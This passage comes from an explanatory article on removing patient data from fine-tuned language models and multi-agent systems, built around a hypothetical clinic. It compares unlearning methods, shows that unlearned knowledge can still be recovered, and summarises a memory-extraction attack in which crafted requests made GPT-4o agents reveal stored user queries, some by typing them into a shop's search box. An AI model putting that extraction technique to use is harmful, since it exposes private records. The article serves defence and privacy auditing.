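Reisizadeh and colleagues did include such a model, also on TOFU. With 128 samples per question, the model retrained without the facts gave the right answer at least once for 62.2% of questions, compared with 88.6% for the original model and 74.5% for the model after NPO. NPO had therefore removed about half of the leakage that training had added. With a single sample, the figures were 16.9%, 28.8% and 20.6%, so an audit that sampled each question once would have overestimated the reduction at about two-thirds.

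Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose RULE, which samples the model during unlearning and adds any leaked answers to the material the model must forget. RULE reduced the 128-sample figure to 4.1% without making the model worse at the remaining facts. But the figure for a model that never saw the data is much higher, at 62.2%, so someone who noticed that a model was unusually bad at questions about Varga might infer that the clinic had deleted her record.

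Further training can also undo unlearning. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), the methods that looked best before further training tended to lose the most of their effect after it. RMU had brought one model's accuracy on the forgotten material close to chance, and further training raised it by 28 percentage points. Indirect questions can also recover forgotten material, and *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that questions requiring several steps of reasoning often recovered more than direct ones.

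A study by Anthropic suggests why. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report, the researchers examined 23 models that had been put through unlearning to remove hacking knowledge. Some scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. But when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the written-out answers, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right one first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. In a few models, restoring several dozen of about 460,000 neurons brought back some suppressed answers.

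A single record from fine-tuning may be easier to remove than hacking knowledge, which comes from a great deal of pretraining text. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* reports that retraining failed to recover randomly generated birthdays that a model had learned through fine-tuning and then unlearned. The researchers had recovered them at first, but only because of an error in the dataset. In *Sleeping Secrets*, further training likewise revived almost none of the email addresses a model had explicitly unlearned. Unlearning might therefore work fairly well on a random insurance number, at least against someone who can only retrain the model. The postcode result is a reason not to rely on it against someone who can read token probabilities.

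### Answering a deletion request

If Varga asks the clinic to delete her data, a good unlearning score doesn't prove that the data is gone from the model. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that the assessment of one method could change when the questions were in another language, and recommends that benchmarks report which ways of getting at the information they tested. Gupta and colleagues found few leaks when they translated plain questions into seven languages, but they measured those leaks by word overlap, so this result can't be compared with their main one.

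Average results are even less useful to a single patient. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) tested a score that gave some indication of which models would recover forgotten facts after more training, but was close to random at predicting which individual facts would return. The clinic could perhaps tell a regulator that most deleted records would stay hidden, but it couldn't promise Varga that hers would.

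The clinic can remove her notes, and any other note that mentions her, and fine-tune the original base model again, which is a better option than most developers of base models have. With 5,000 notes and LoRA, this should be affordable, especially if the clinic handles deletion requests in batches. The new model may still predict her diagnosis from her age and medication, but it can't have learned it from her notes. Unlearning could reduce the risk while she waits for the next batch. Neither method affects copies of the old weights that a partner already holds, or student models trained on the old model's outputs.

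### Keeping records in a store instead

The clinic could also keep patients' details out of the weights. It would fine-tune the model on notes without identifiers, to teach it the style of a summary, and keep the full records in a database. When an agent asks about Varga, the software would add her record to the context only if the agent has permission to see it. The clinic couldn't apply such rules to details in the weights, because every client queries the same weights.

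A store without those checks can leak a great deal. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*, attacked two agents built on GPT-4o that kept users' past queries as examples for later tasks. One answered clinicians' questions about health records, and the other shopped online. Each stored 200 queries and, when it received a new request, added the three or four most similar queries to its context. The attacker could only send requests, and used GPT-4 to write 30 of them.

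These requests extracted 50 different stored queries from the health agent and 26 from the shopping agent. More than 80% of the requests revealed everything the agent had retrieved, so extraction was limited mainly by what the software put in the context. Switching the health agent from matching queries by spelling to matching them by meaning reduced the number extracted from 50 to 20. The attack made the shopping agent type the stored queries into the shop's search box, where a filter on text replies wouldn't have caught them.

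An access check before retrieval would have prevented this leak, provided the software could identify the user, because the model can't reveal a stored record that never enters its context. Telling the model to keep retrieved records secret is a much weaker safeguard.

Storing key facts instead of full messages in an agent's memory can also reduce leakage. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid random codes in 500 chat histories and then questioned an agent with a memory of those chats. When the memory held the users' full messages, Gemma 3 12B revealed 73% of the codes on average. When it held only a list of key facts, the model revealed 29%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions fell only from 57% to 52%. GPT-4o-mini gave similar results.

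This reduction may not apply to medical facts. A random code looks unimportant, so a summary often leaves it out, but a summary of key facts would keep a fact like Varga's diabetes.

The team also tested deletion on 50 of the histories. The agents still revealed about one code in five from the summaries after the team deleted the original messages, the same rate as with no deletion. The rate fell to zero when the team rewrote the summaries from the cleaned messages, deleted the affected text everywhere, or replaced each code with a redaction mark. With only 50 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. The test looked only for exact codes, so it would have missed reworded facts, and it didn't cover caches.

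Deletion from a store is still far easier to check than deletion from a model's weights. The clinic can list every place that holds a copy of Varga's record, including summaries, search indexes, logs and backups, and search each one after deleting the record. A store with access checks is the better choice for facts about individual patients. Fine-tuning suits what the notes have in common, such as vocabulary and layout.

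### Controlling messages between agents

Even with good access checks, an agent that is allowed to see a record can pass it to one that isn't. The clinic can limit this in several ways.

| Control | In the clinic | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed message format | The booking agent receives a date, a time and a department from a menu, with no free text | A design recommendation |
| Only the fields a task needs | The insurer's agent receives the treatment code for one claim, without the rest of the note | AgentLeak measured the oversharing that this should prevent, but didn't test the remedy |
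| Permissions by recipient | Software checks who will receive a message, and for what purpose, before it leaves | Long-established practice in databases |
| Labels that follow the data | A summary of Varga's note keeps the note's restrictions when an agent stores or forwards it | Lahjouji and Colaco recommend it above other advanced controls |
| Logs of internal channels | The clinic records each message, tool call and memory entry | Necessary for tracing leaks, but AgentLeak found private data in the logs themselves |
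| Defending agents share histories and vote | Any agent can block an answer that would complete a sensitive combination | Tested by Patil and colleagues, with a loss of some harmless answers |

Fixed output formats should work well against accidental leaks from the weights. A model that can only choose one of 20 departments cannot output an insurance number, although its choice of department can still reveal something. A reference number is riskier because the model could put a memorised four-digit code there, so ordinary software should fill in that field.

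Information-flow control uses labels that follow the data. Lahjouji and Colaco favour it because it is the only mechanism they survey that covers both answers that become sensitive in combination and inferences that build up over several sessions. It works less well for a fine-tuned model. Text from a database arrives with a label, but text generated from the weights doesn't, and nobody can tell which patient's record influenced it. The clinic would have to give every output the strictest label of any record in the training data, which would make most outputs unusable outside the clinic. This is another reason to keep identifiers out of the weights.

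The controls the clinic can enforce depend on who runs the other agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish systems run by one organisation, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. The clinic can restrict and log its own booking agent's memory. It can't inspect the memory of the insurer's agent, so it needs a contract specifying what the insurer may store and should assume that it can't take back anything it sends. The report provides a framework for choosing controls but doesn't measure how well they work.

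Lahjouji and Colaco found no benchmark that tests an agent across databases, memory, tools and messages under a single privacy policy. The clinic can at least test its own controls with the canary patients from its team audit. It would run the same tasks with free-text messages and then with fixed fields, and use the logs to count how many codes reach each agent. It should also count the tasks the agents fail to complete, since a format that is too narrow may lead staff to send the missing details another way.
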